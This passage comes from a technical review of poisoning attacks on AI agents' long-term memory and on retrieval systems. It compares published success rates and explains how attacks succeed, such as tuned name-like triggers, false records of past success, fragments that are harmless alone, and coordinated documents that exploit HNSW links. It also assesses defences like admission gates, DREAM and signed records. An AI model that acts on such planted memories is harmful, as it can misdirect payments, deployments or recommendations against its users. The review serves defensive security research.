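Here $W$ means that the agent writes the claim to memory, $S$ that the claim survives, $R$ that a search recalls it, and $A$ that the agent acts on it. Each probability after the first applies only to cases that passed the earlier steps. This illustration uses invented rates to follow 1,000 emails through the four steps.

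| Step | Chance of passing, given the earlier steps | Emails left |
|---|---|---|
| The agent saves the claim | 90% | 900 |
| The claim survives summarising | 80% | 720 |
| A later search recalls it | 50% | 360 |
| The agent acts on it | 40% | 144 |

The attack succeeds 14.4 per cent of the time, although three of its four steps each succeed at least half the time. Halving the success rate of any one step halves the overall rate, so a defender can work on whichever step is easiest to control.

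Published rates often cover only part of this sequence. Torres and colleagues report that about 98 per cent of their emails left the false content in memory and that the agents' later behaviour reflected it about 60 per cent of the time. By contrast, *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, June 2026) found that many attempts failed at each stage. The study tested two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers first checked whether the agent had saved the false content or a paraphrase of it. When it had, they started a new session with a related request and checked whether the response followed the false memory. Multiplying the two rates gives the overall figures below.

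| Attack | OpenClaw, saved | OpenClaw, followed if saved | OpenClaw, overall | Hermes, saved | Hermes, followed if saved | Hermes, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% |
| Instruction that takes effect when the user agrees to something | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70.5% |
| Claim repeated so that a summary keeps it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59.5% |
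| False fact without any instruction | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| False record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26.0% |
| Harmful step in a procedure that the agent saves as a skill | – | – | – | 58.3% | 61.7% | 36.0% |

The success rate for one stage of an attack can be misleading. OpenClaw saved the conditional instructions almost four times as often as the direct ones but followed them much less often, so the two attacks had similar overall success rates.

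Hermes was more vulnerable than OpenClaw to every attack tested on both agents. Its instructions encourage it to save information more freely, and it condenses its memory when the memory reaches 2,200 characters. It also puts its saved memories into the system prompt at the start of each session, so recall is automatic. OpenClaw recalls memories only when the model searches for them.

Dash and colleagues conclude that the features that make memory useful over long tasks also make an agent easier to poison. Their comparison suggests this but doesn't isolate those features, because the two agents differ in many ways. They also did not measure how much more useful Hermes's memory was.

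### What selective memory does to a planted record

The best-known early attack, AgentPoison (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), assumes direct access to the store. The attacker adds harmful records and tunes a trigger, a short phrase that makes a search return those records whenever a request contains it. MINJA (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) needs only ordinary queries. The attacker's conversations lead the agent to save misleading reasoning, which it may reuse when someone asks a similar question. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a false note that one patient's data is stored under another patient, which could lead an agent to retrieve the wrong prescriptions.

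Both attacks are less effective when the memory system rewrites a conversation before saving it. To address this problem, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) retested the older attacks and introduced their own in *MemPoison* (the May paper, not the unrelated 2026 paper with the same name). They gave a personal assistant 2,000 ordinary memories and planted one false record through conversation, adapting AgentPoison to work without direct access. The table shows how often the assistant's answer followed the planted record when the question was designed to activate it.

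| Memory system | AgentPoison | MINJA | MemPoison (May) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store that keeps the original text | 72% | 45% | 99% |
| A-Mem | 31% | 26% | 89% |
| LangMem | 2% | 3% | 83% |
| Mem0 | 2% | 3% | 95% |

AgentPoison can fail against a system with selective memory, which may discard the trigger as irrelevant, save it separately from the harmful content, or reword it so that later requests no longer match. MINJA relies on a chain of reasoning, and the system may keep only parts of it.

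The May attack links the trigger and the harmful content in one coherent statement, so the system tends to save them together. It also makes the trigger resemble a name, because models tend to copy names unchanged when they summarise. When Wang and colleagues removed the linking statement in their tests, Mem0 still stored both parts in half of the attempts, but the search never ranked the planted record first and the attack never succeeded.

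The attack also tunes the trigger so that texts containing it have similar embeddings, far from those of ordinary memories. With one planted record among 1,000 to 7,000 benign ones, the search ranked the planted record first for more than 95 per cent of requests that contained the trigger. The number of benign records made little difference because their embeddings were rarely as close to the request's.

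Planted records also survived when the system merged related memories. The attack succeeded 96 per cent of the time after 10 rounds of ordinary conversation and 92 per cent after 40. Over the same period, the assistant's accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 93 to 81 per cent, as merging did more damage to genuine memories than to the planted one.

These success rates apply only to requests that contain the trigger, so the overall risk to a user also depends on how often the trigger appears. An attacker could hide the trigger in a web page or document, but the agent would then have to read it.

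An attack's success can depend heavily on which model decides what to save. In the May paper, Wang and colleagues also tested Hermes, where the same model writes the memories and answers the questions. They presented a harmful medical recommendation as the user's own preference. With Claude Opus 4.6, Hermes stored it in 20 per cent of attempts, and the attack succeeded in 12 per cent. With GPT-5.4, the figures were 83 and 71 per cent, and with Qwen3-max, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2.5 both were 100 per cent. But when a separate memory system wrote the memories and Claude Opus 4.6 only answered, the attack succeeded 88 per cent of the time. Claude was evidently much better at refusing to save the false memory than at ignoring one already in the store.

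### False records of success

Many agents save records of successful tasks and use them as examples for similar tasks. An attacker can exploit this without a trigger by planting a false record of success. Srivastava and He (2025) tested this attack in *MemoryGraft* on DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent in the MetaGPT framework, using GPT-4o. Their planted records described unsafe shortcuts as safe and validated. One such shortcut was to skip a data check and mark it as passed.

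The store held 100 benign records and 10 planted ones. For each request, the agent retrieved the three best keyword matches and the three best embedding matches and merged the lists, so a planted record needed to rank in the top three in only one search. Across 12 ordinary data-analysis requests, 23 of the 48 records retrieved (47.9 per cent) were planted, although planted records made up 9 per cent of the store.

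That figure is a share of the retrieved records, not the retrieval success rate. Each request could return at most six records, so the 23 planted ones could have come from as few as four of the 12 requests or from all of them.

Srivastava and He argue that the agent goes on to imitate the unsafe shortcuts, but their figures measure only retrieval. Dash and colleagues' results for false records of success give a better idea of the effect on behaviour. Hermes followed such a record in about 35 per cent of the cases in which it had saved one, and OpenClaw in about 12 per cent. The agents and attacks differed from MemoryGraft's, so these rates can't simply be multiplied by its 47.9 per cent.

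How the planted records entered the store also limits what the result shows. The agent read an attacker's document and ran code in it that built the whole store, including the benign records. Records couldn't be planted this way in an agent that doesn't run code from documents. Srivastava and He also wrote all the records and requests by hand, while an agent with thousands of its own past tasks would have many more benign records to choose from.

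### Harm that no single record contains

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, July 2026) is about records that look harmless individually. For example, an attacker might mention in one conversation that a company has two places to deploy its software, in another that the new one responds faster, and in a third that the new one has a certain address. An agent that recalls all three statements may deploy the company's software to a server the attacker controls.

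Gao and colleagues compared this kind of attack with two that each use a single record. In the first, the record is harmful on its face, such as a claim that the company's software service has moved to the attacker's address. In the second, the record matters only in a particular situation, such as an instruction to copy an outsider into the email with the monthly financial report. They ran 1,227 cases on ten models and counted an attack as successful if the final response matched the attacker's intended outcome. The table also shows the effect of checking each new record for consistency before saving it.

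| Attack | No defence | Check before saving |
|---|---|---|
| One openly harmful record | 45.4% | 4.8% |
| Several records, harmful together | 51.7% | 22.5% |
| One record that matters only in a certain situation | 76.7% | 27.8% |

The check stopped most of the openly harmful records but missed many of the others because their text showed fewer signs of harm. Attacks that use several records work only if the search returns every necessary piece, which is as hard as finding every tool for a task that needs several. In the study, a defence that gave less weight to unreliable sources during retrieval cut the success rate of these attacks to 17.0 per cent, but it hardly affected the openly harmful records, which still succeeded 43.7 per cent of the time.

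To measure how the pieces work together, Gao and colleagues removed records from the search results and ran the request again. For two records, they calculated

$$\Omega=\Delta_1+\Delta_2-\Delta_{12}$$

where $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the changes in the response when one of the records is missing, and $\Delta_{12}$ is the change when both are. Suppose both records are essential and the attack's effect has a size of 1. Removing either record, or both, then causes a change of 1, so $\Omega=1+1-1=1$. If each record contributes half of the effect separately, $\Omega=0.5+0.5-1=0$.

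Removing all the planted pieces reduced the study's measure of harm by 0.478 on average. $\Omega$ averaged 0.176, but it would have been about 0.478 if every piece had been essential. The planted pieces therefore depended on one another only partly. Removing one piece may stop some of these attacks, but in others the remaining pieces can still mislead the agent.

### How false memories spread

Most of these tests end after one later request, but a real agent keeps working and adding to its memory. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed false memories through as many as 60 consecutive tasks. The tasks came from AgentDojo and covered office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. The attacker intervened only once, by adding text to a result that the agent read. In the banking tasks, for example, the attacker tried to make the agent transfer a small sum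 to the attacker's account.

The researchers tested five memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna: A-Mem, Letta, Mem0, Graphiti and Memora. Graphiti extracts facts and connects them in a graph, while Memora links short facts to fuller records of the sessions they came from. The researchers used a language model to improve the attack over several rounds in a separate practice environment. This table shows the results of the improved attacks in runs where all tasks were of the same type.

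| Memory system | False memory saved | Recalled in later tasks | Acted on when recalled | Acted on, all later tasks | Recalls that included a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 97.9% | 93.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% | 62.8% |
| Graphiti | 100.0% | 30.6% | 30.4% | 9.3% | 37.3% |
| Letta | 95.7% | 72.2% | 64.1% | 46.3% | 53.5% |
| Mem0 | 77.4% | 71.7% | 29.3% | 21.0% | 46.1% |
| Memora | 98.9% | 92.8% | 32.1% | 29.8% | 52.3% |

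Multiplying the second and third percentages in each row gives the fourth. The recall rate already includes the runs in which the system saved nothing, so the saving rate isn't a separate factor.

Saving a false memory isn't enough for an attack to succeed, because the memory system's search may not return it. In one banking run with an unimproved attack, Graphiti kept the attacker's text word for word in its record of the session. But its search returns only the facts it has extracted, and those didn't include the attacker's instruction.

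The model also affects how often an agent recalls a false memory and acts on it. When Yang and colleagues ran the same Letta attacks with GLM-5.3 Flash, the agent recalled the false memory in every later task but acted on it in only 15 per cent of them. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent recalled the false memory less often but acted on it in three times as many tasks.

Text that an attacker had tuned for memory was more likely to succeed in a later task than when the agent first read it. With A-Mem, the agent carried out the instruction in 19 per cent of the first sessions but in 44 per cent of the later tasks. The later rate was also higher for the other four systems. The tuning rewarded later success, so this doesn't show that models generally trust memories more than new text. With the original attacks, the immediate rate was higher for every system.

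A false memory can last because the original stays in the store or because the agent copies it. If the agent recalls the instruction and makes the transfer, the memory system then saves an account of that session, which may describe the transfer as normal practice. Some systems also rewrite older notes when they add new ones. Yang and colleagues left recalled memories out of the record that each system received after a session, so the copies in their tests weren't just the recalled text being saved again.

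The last column of the table combines recalls that included both the original and a copy with those that included only copies. Improving the attacks raised the share of recalls that included a copy from 18–40 per cent to 37–63 per cent. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching memories may make the instruction seem like an established requirement.

A harmless memory can also lead to a harmful one. In one search, Memora found 12 facts and followed their links to seven fuller records. One of the harmless facts led to a record that the search had not matched directly, and that record contained the attacker's text. A filter that examined only the direct matches would have missed the false memory.

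### Useful memory and exposure

In another test, Yang and colleagues loaded each system with an average of 48 ordinary conversations before the attack. The tasks that followed came from all four areas of work. They ended each run with a question about the earlier conversations to measure how well the system still recalled genuine information.

| Memory system | Correct answers about earlier conversations | Later tasks in which the agent acted on the false memory | Runs in which it did so at least once |
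|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 76.9% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Memora | 75.0% | 5.3% | 45.2% |
| Graphiti | 70.2% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 65.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 64.4% | 2.6% | 21.8% |

The two systems that remembered genuine information best were also the most exposed to poisoning. This supports Dash and colleagues' argument more directly than their own comparison does, because the test ran every memory system with the same agent model and tasks. But Graphiti answered more questions correctly than Mem0 and was poisoned less often, so a design can be better on both measures. The test used only 31 conversation histories, so small differences in accuracy may not mean much.

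The rates per task are low, but an agent does many tasks. With Memora, the agent acted on the false memory in about one in 19 later tasks, but did so at least once in almost half of the runs.

Letta was more vulnerable to a false memory planted before it had built up a long history. It keeps a small core memory permanently in the agent's context. In runs without the earlier conversations, a false memory planted in the first task often entered that core, and the agent still acted on it in about 15 per cent of tasks more than 30 sessions later. When the store already held a long history, Letta recalled the false memory in only 8 per cent of later tasks, and the agent never acted on it. Yang and colleagues suggest that the existing memories influenced what Letta promoted to its core.

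An attacker may also want something much less conspicuous than a bank transfer. In MemoryDojo's travel tasks, the attacker's aim was to make the agent recommend a particular hotel. Companies have a commercial reason to try this. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers published *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, a report on what they term AI recommendation poisoning. Yang and colleagues cite it as evidence that persistent memory poisoning is a practical risk. Dash and colleagues also cite published cases involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. Such cases show that real products can be vulnerable, but they can't give a success rate because they leave out failed attempts.

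A false preference for one hotel could be harder for a user to notice than an unexpected payment, so it could stay in memory longer and influence more decisions.

### Repairing a poisoned memory

If an operator knows exactly which records are false, removing them usually corrects the agent's responses. In the July *MemPoison* study, Gao and colleagues removed the planted records from the search results and repeated requests that had produced the attacker's intended response. The response became correct in 95.7 per cent of cases where the attack had used one openly harmful record, 88.9 per cent where it had used several records that worked together, and 92.2 per cent where it had used a record that mattered only in a certain situation.

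An operator cleaning up after a real attack rarely has such a list, and the agent may have copied the false memories in the meantime. The recalls recorded in MemoryDojo's same-type tasks give a rough estimate of how much the copies matter. If the operator hid every original false memory from the search but left all the copies, between 37 and 63 per cent of the recalls would still include false content. Deleting the originals early would do better, because it would also prevent some of the copying.

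Finding the copies requires a history of the store. Yang and colleagues compared the store before and after the attack to identify the original false records, then traced the false content in later records. An operator could instead restore a backup from before the attack, but this would also remove every legitimate memory saved since then. To remove only the false content, the system would need to log where each memory came from and which earlier memories the agent had read when creating it.

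Srivastava and He propose that the agent add a digital signature to each record of a task it has completed successfully. The search would ignore any record without a valid signature. This would stop the MemoryGraft attack, in which an outsider's code writes the records, provided the code can't reach the signing key. It would not necessarily stop the agent from copying a false memory into new records, because an agent that completes a task by following one could sign the new record as a genuine success.

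Liu and colleagues' repair method, DREAM, doesn't delete suspicious memories. It makes them less likely to appear in search results, by analogy with research on how people forget unwanted memories. Each memory has a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and the search multiplies its cosine similarity to the request by this weight. Between tasks, the system adds a little random noise to every embedding and gives each memory a stability score. It treats a memory as suspicious if its score is well below the average. The weight of a suspicious memory then shrinks in each round:

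$$w_{\text{new}}=w\,e^{-\lambda},\qquad \lambda=\lambda_0(1+ks)(1-c)$$

Here $s$ measures how suspicious the memory has looked over time, $c$ measures how useful and reliable it has been in past tasks, and $\lambda_0$ and $k$ control the speed of forgetting.

Suppose $\lambda_0=0.2$ and $k=4$. For a highly suspicious memory with no record of usefulness, $s=1$ and $c=0$, so $\lambda=1$. After three rounds, its weight falls from 1 to 0.05. Even if its similarity to a request is 0.95, its score is about 0.05, so almost any genuine memory on the subject will outrank it. If the same memory has a usefulness of $c=0.8$, then $\lambda=0.2$, and its weight after three rounds is still 0.55.

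This gradual approach lets the system recover from mistakes, because the weight can rise again. But a false memory that seems to help the agent finish tasks could build up a record of usefulness and fade more slowly. A true memory that no task has needed yet, such as a note about an allergy, could also fade, because the system restores weight only to memories that pass the noise test and have proved useful.

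The noise test itself may depend heavily on the embedding model. Its score combines three terms:

$$R=\text{sim}(\tilde v,v)+\text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\text{sim}(\tilde v,v)-\text{sim}(\tilde v,\bar v)}{\tau}\right)+e^{2(\text{sim}(\tilde v,v)-1)}$$

Here $v$ is the original embedding, $\tilde v$ is the version with noise, $\bar v$ is the average of all embeddings in the store, and sim is cosine similarity. The sigmoid turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ sets how steep it is.

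The noise is equally strong in every direction, so if all the embeddings have the same length, it changes their directions by the same amount on average, whatever the memories contain. The first and last terms then can't distinguish false memories from honest ones, except by chance. Only the middle term can, because it gives a lower score to memories near the centre of the store. This should help against planted hubs, which are near the centre, but it may be less effective against records like those in the May *MemPoison* attack, which are deliberately far from ordinary memories. If the embeddings differ in length, the first and last terms may also help, because noise changes the direction of a short embedding more.

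Liu and colleagues report that DREAM reduced the success of trigger-based attacks by more than 95 per cent on EHRAgent, an agent that works with medical records. On a question-answering task with GPT-5.4-mini, DREAM cut the attack success rate to near zero and raised accuracy on ordinary questions by 35 per cent. They also report that it was robust against injection attacks such as MINJA. Compared with A-MemGuard, a defence that checks memories as the agent uses them, DREAM was up to 2.13 times as fast and used up to 37.7 per cent fewer tokens.

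DREAM compares each memory with the average for the store, so it relies on only a small share of the memories being false. Copies of false memories can make this less reliable as they accumulate, because they shift the average towards themselves. A copy based on the agent's own actions may also look much like any other record of its work.

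## Whether a larger store dilutes planted entries

A larger store isn't necessarily safer, because a planted entry, like an honest one, competes only with entries close enough to the query to take its place in the results. Adding honest entries that aren't that close makes the planted entry a smaller share of the store without giving it more competition.

Most of the evidence comes from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers questions using documents that a search returns. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compares 13 attacks, and *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) cites it for the finding that attacks work less well on enlarged collections.

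Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, saw no link between a collection's size and the attack's success when they compared 11 collections ranging from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. They planted one document for each of 100 queries per collection and checked whether it reached the top five. Success depended on how similar the fifth-ranked legitimate document was to the query, because the planted document has to rank above it. In a medical collection where the attack always worked, the average similarity of that fifth document was about 0.64. In MSMARCO, a set of web passages, it was about 0.75 when the attack worked and as high as 0.82 when it failed. The attacker knew each query in advance, which is the easiest case for an attack, and comparing different collections doesn't show what happens when one of them grows.

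*Poisoning the corpora of protein design systems during pre-training and retrieval* (2026) varied both the closeness of honest records and their number. The paper's system designs proteins from written requests and searches 712,248 records, many of which follow the same template. Requests in that template had very close honest matches. When the researchers wrote the requests in free text instead and kept the store the same, the share captured by records planted for them rose from 58 to 97 per cent. Capture also rose steadily as they removed honest records. A larger store therefore offers some protection, but only if enough of its honest entries are close to the query.

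### Queries the attacker has not seen

An attacker often knows the subject users will ask about but not their exact questions. In *Poisoning the Neighborhood*, Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested this case with stores of Wikipedia documents. For each of eight topics, such as treating diabetes, they planted 40 or 60 documents and asked 5,000 questions that the attacker had not used. Each search returned five documents.

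The first tests used two existing attacks. PoisonedRAG writes documents to match particular queries, while Topic-FlipRAG rewrites existing documents to match features that many queries on a topic share. PoisonedRAG's documents reached the top five results for every query they were written for. On unseen queries, its retrieval success rate fell from 90.8 per cent among 10,000 documents to 9.6 per cent among 100,000. With 40 planted documents, Topic-FlipRAG's rate fell from 93.7 per cent among 10,000 documents to 9.2 per cent among 500,000.

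A general collection of 10,000 documents probably contains very few about treating diabetes, so a planted document written for one diabetes question can be among the five closest to a different diabetes question. A larger collection is more likely to have legitimate documents that match that second question more closely.

The small number of queries PoisonedRAG targeted also contributed to its collapse. Chen and colleagues gave it four documents per query, so its 40 documents covered just ten queries. The result shows that a large store weakens an attack on a few queries when users ask other ones, but not that the store protects the ten targeted queries.

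### The effect of a limited search budget

These tests used HNSW, the approximate search method. It checks only a limited number of documents per search, so it can miss a planted document that an exact search would have ranked in the top five.

Chen and colleagues tested Topic-FlipRAG, an attack that builds planted documents from a set of queries, using both exact search and HNSW, an approximate search method. For those same queries, the attack's retrieval success rate was 8.6 percentage points lower with HNSW than with exact search among 500,000 documents, and 17.4 points lower among a million. Unseen queries showed the same trend. Experiments that use exact search can therefore overstate how often searches of a large store return planted entries.

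Operators accept these misses for speed. With 500,000 documents, an exact search took 70.5 milliseconds on average and HNSW took 0.7. With a small search budget, a search can miss planted entries, but it can miss legitimate ones in the same way.

### Planted documents that lead to one another

Chen and colleagues then designed an attack for HNSW. Most of the planted documents address different kinds of question within the topic, and a few combine themes from several kinds. The attacker can't edit the graph, but HNSW links each new entry to entries with similar embeddings, so related planted documents become linked to one another. When a search reaches one planted document, it examines its neighbours and finds more, some of which may be closer to the query.

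The table shows results with 40 planted documents and Llama 3.1 8B as the answering model. An attack succeeded if the answer adopted the attacker's claim and promoted the product or treatment the attacker had chosen.

| Documents in store | PoisonedRAG, retrieved | Topic-FlipRAG, retrieved | Coordinated documents, retrieved | Coordinated documents, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 5.6% | 9.2% | 88.7% | 41.3% |
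| 1 million | 1.2% | 4.3% | 78.1% | 32.8% |
| 2 million | 0.4% | 1.8% | 72.5% | 29.5% |

With 60 coordinated documents in a store of 2 million, retrieval success was 74.0 per cent and attack success was 31.29 per cent, the highest at that size. The larger store weakened this attack too, but far less than the others. Even when the search returned a planted document, the model usually didn't promote what the attacker wanted.

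The links explain only part of the advantage. Chen and colleagues built another set of 40 documents without the few that connect the rest. With a very small search budget of 16, retrieval success among 2 million documents was 65.9 per cent for the full set and 56.3 per cent for the set without the connecting documents. With exact search, the two sets differed by less than one point, so nearly all of this gain came from the graph. But the gain also fell to less than one point at a budget of 256, and the main tests used 128. Most of the attack's success therefore seems to come from covering many different questions, which would help against any kind of search.

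This coverage required very few documents. After the researchers removed half of the 40 at random, the remaining 20 made up only 0.001 per cent of the store of 2 million but still reached the top five for 60.8 per cent of queries.

Results also varied between specialised stores of the same size. Among 2 million documents from PubMed, a medical database, 40 planted documents reached the results for 48.0 per cent of health queries. In the store built from EPA-HERO, a US environmental research database, they did so for 93.1 per cent of queries about household and public safety. The queries also differed, so the stores may not explain the whole difference, but it fits the view that the number of honest documents close to the query matters more than the total number of documents.

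Chen and colleagues tested document retrieval, not tool selection by agents. A model answering a question can combine claims from several documents, while an agent usually has to pick one tool and may prefer a legitimate one. The two models that answered the questions were also fairly small. The 31.29 per cent figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often an agent would choose a planted tool, though an HNSW index of tools would link similar planted entries in the same way.

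### One false memory among thousands

An agent's memory is usually much smaller than these collections, and an attacker may have only one false memory in it. In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how the effect of such a memory changes as legitimate ones accumulate. The attacker publishes text that an agent may read and save, and optimizes that text on local copies of various agents, without access to the victim's agent.

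They report three rates:

- The write rate is the share of attempts in which the saved memory keeps the attacker's intended meaning.
- The retrieval rate is the share in which a memory made from the attacker's text appears in the top-k, even if the harmful part has gone.
- The use rate is the share in which the agent's answer or actions meet the attacker's goal after the text has passed through the whole process.

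The researchers varied the number of honest memories from 100 to 3,000, and each search returned five memories. In one of the four set-ups, the attacker had practised on an agent identical to the target. In the other three, the practice agent differed from the target in its memory system, its models or both.

The write rate stayed stable as the store grew. The agent decides what to save when it reads the attacker's text, before that text has to rank against stored memories in a search. Some memory systems, such as Mem0, look up similar facts before saving a new one, so older memories could in principle affect what gets saved, but the set-ups with Mem0 showed no such effect.

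Competition from honest memories made the false memory less likely to be retrieved. In the worst case for the attacker, its retrieval rate fell from 99 to 77 per cent, a small drop compared with the roughly thirtyfold fall in its share of the store. With 3,000 honest memories, its use rate was still between 59 and 69 per cent.

Shortening the list of results had a larger effect. With 1,000 honest memories, the use rate was 67 to 73 per cent when the search returned five memories and 34 to 39 per cent when it returned one. Evidently, the false memory was often among the five results without being the closest match. But returning only one memory would leave the agent without useful information, especially when a question depends on several past conversations.

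A longer list might also weaken an attack by giving the model more genuine evidence. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) suggests this happens when the list grows to 20 but the number of planted documents stays at five. Zang and colleagues saw no sign of this with a single false memory, whose use rate levelled off as the list grew from five to nine.

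They also compared adding related and unrelated memories, using a search that gives less weight to older entries. After 100 further sessions, the false memory's use rate was 57 to 66 per cent with unrelated memories and 49 to 59 per cent with related ones. Both tests added the same number of sessions, so the difference comes from how closely the new memories competed with the false one.

In the July *MemPoison* study, Gao and colleagues tested smaller histories on Mem0 and MemGPT, another memory system. As the number of stored records rose from 50 to 500, attack success fell by 11 to 25 percentage points, but only to 39 to 44 per cent. The test may understate how much ordinary growth reduces attack success, because about 90 per cent of the added records were on other subjects and the researchers left out any that closely resembled the target. Mem0's figures came from a combined keyword and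 embedding search. With embeddings alone, its attack success at 500 records was about 21 per cent.

### Dilution before anything is stored

Legitimate material can also weaken an attack before the agent saves anything. In another test by Zang and colleagues, a tool returned the attacker's text either alone or with nine other items. Adding the other items reduced the write rate from 75–83 per cent to 52–61 per cent, and the use rate from 71–76 per cent to 47–52 per cent. The attacker's text had to compete with these items when the model decided what was worth remembering.

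*Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect in OpenClaw, an agent that periodically checks email, news or social sites in the background. What it reads enters the same session as the user's conversation. The researchers built a private copy of a social network for agents and planted false posts there, such as a recommendation for a software version with a known security flaw. The posts contained no instructions to the agent.

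In the first version of the test, the agent read only the false post. In the second, it browsed 20 posts, one of them false, and the feed kept growing. The user later asked the agent to save useful findings, then started a new session with a related task. The table shows the results for two kinds of request, without web search in the later session.

| User's request | False post alone, saved | One post in 20, saved | False post alone, later influence | One post in 20, later influence |
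|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual hint to note anything interesting | 26.7% | 8.9% | 17.8% | 4.4% |
| Explicit request to review the session and save findings | 91.1% | 28.9% | 75.6% | 17.8% |

The agent saved none of the false posts when the user didn't ask it to save anything. When the user explicitly asked, dilution cut the save rate by about two-thirds and the false posts' later influence by about three-quarters. But the agent still saved the false post far more often than one might expect from its one-in-20 share of the feed.

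The comparison doesn't isolate dilution, because OpenClaw could also trim older material from the session as the agent browsed. Each percentage appears to cover only 45 runs (five agent personalities times nine false posts), so 28.9 per cent would be 13 runs. All the agents used Claude Haiku 4.5 and the version of OpenClaw from 24 January 2026. Developers later proposed a change that would remove some background activity from the session record, but Zhang and colleagues argue that the shared session is still a risk.

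The false post is at a disadvantage here because the agent saves only part of what it reads. Once the agent saves the post, the rest of the feed matters much less, and the false memory competes mainly with the other memories in the store.

### A fixed number or a fixed percentage

Some studies keep the number of planted entries fixed as the store grows, while others report planted entries as a percentage of the store. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) gives both the number and the percentage because they can lead to opposite conclusions about dilution.

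As an illustration, suppose an attacker plants 40 transcription tools in a catalogue of 10,000, where one honest tool in a thousand is for transcription. Suppose also that all transcription tools, honest or planted, are equally likely to take any place in the results and that other tools never appear. With $G$ honest and $P$ planted transcription tools, the chance that at least one planted tool reaches the top five is

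$$1-\frac{\binom{G}{5}}{\binom{G+P}{5}}$$

The catalogue then grows to a million entries.

| Catalogue | Planted tools | Share of catalogue | Honest transcription tools | Chance of a planted tool in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 entries | 40 | 0.4% | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 1 million, same number planted | 40 | 0.004% | 1,000 | 18% |
| 1 million, same percentage planted | 4,000 | 0.4% | 1,000 | over 99.9% |
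| 1 million, same number planted, no new honest transcription tools | 40 | 0.004% | 10 | over 99.9% |

Keeping planted tools at a fixed percentage of the catalogue prevents dilution only because the attacker publishes 100 times as many of them, which takes more resources and is easier to notice. In the last row, their share of the catalogue falls to a hundredth of its original level with no effect, because all the new entries are on other subjects.

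The percentage of planted tools an attack needs in one catalogue can't be applied to another. ToolFlood planted tools equal to about 1 per cent of a catalogue of 11,759 to capture one kind of task. In a catalogue of a million, 1 per cent would be 10,000 tools, but an attacker might need far fewer. The number depends on how many requests the planted tools must cover and how closely the legitimate tools match those requests.

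The illustration also understates the attacker's advantage, because attackers write their entries to outrank legitimate ones. When an agent retrieves the top k entries, about k well-matched planted entries can fill the results for one query, however large the store is.

Dilution had little effect on an attack on known queries in Qian's experiment. Qian planted one document for each of 3,452 queries and enlarged the collection from 100,000 passages to 21 million, which cut the planted share from 3.45 to 0.016 per cent. The planted document reached the top ten for 86.4 per cent of queries in the smallest collection and 74.2 per cent in the largest. The figures for the three largest collections come from a sample of 1,500 queries.

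Attack success, judged by whether the model endorsed the false claim, fell further, from 59.8 to 41.5 per cent. Qian suggests that honest documents in the results weakened the planted document's influence. The planted document's rank may also have reduced it, because the standard set-up gave the model only five documents. A planted document that slipped from fourth to eighth place would still count as retrieved, but the model would never read it.

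Dilution therefore works best against attackers who plant a few entries and have to guess what users will ask, provided the store gains honest entries on the same subject. It also helps when an agent reads a false claim among many others and saves only some of them. It offers little protection against entries written for a known query or on a subject that few honest entries cover. It is moderately effective against a set of entries that covers a topic's likely questions. The retrieval success of Chen and colleagues' 40 coordinated documents fell 16 points when the store grew from 500,000 to 2 million documents, but they still appeared in the results for most queries.

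## Screening entries on arrival and monitoring what is retrieved

Operators can't rely on a store's size to keep planted entries out of the results, so they need checks. *The Price of Safety* (2026), a paper on the drawbacks of memory defences, groups these checks by when they act: before the system stores an entry, after a search returns it, or just before it affects a decision. A check before storage can keep a planted entry out of every later search, but it has the least information to work with because nobody has yet asked the question that the entry targets.

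### How an admission gate works

An admission gate accepts or rejects an entry before the system stores it. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, designed one to keep out hubs. It works in four steps:

1. The operator collects reference queries that cover what users are likely to ask. Pathak and Sharma used 5,571, made up of real queries and the centres of 500 topic groups.
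2. For each reference query, the system records the similarity score of the tenth-ranked document. A new document has to beat that score to enter the top ten.
3. When a document arrives, the system counts the reference queries whose top ten it would enter.
4. If the count is too high, the gate holds the document for review. Otherwise the document enters the store.

Dividing the count by the number of reference queries, $M$, gives the document's hub score:

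$$h(d)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{sim}(d,q_j)>\tau_j\right]$$

Here $\tau_j$ is the threshold score for reference query $q_j$, and the bracket equals 1 if the document's score exceeds it and 0 otherwise.

The threshold depends on how many false alarms the operator will accept. Pathak and Sharma scored 5,000 ordinary documents and set the threshold so that the gate would flag about 1 per cent of them. The resulting threshold was 0.0007, which corresponds to appearing in the top-ten lists of about four of the 5,571 reference queries. Most documents appear in fewer lists than that. The lists have 55,710 places in total and the store held 100,000 documents, so the average document appears in about 0.56 of them.

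### Results against broad hubs

The table shows how often the gate flagged different kinds of document with its main embedding model.

| Document | Flagged |
|---|---|
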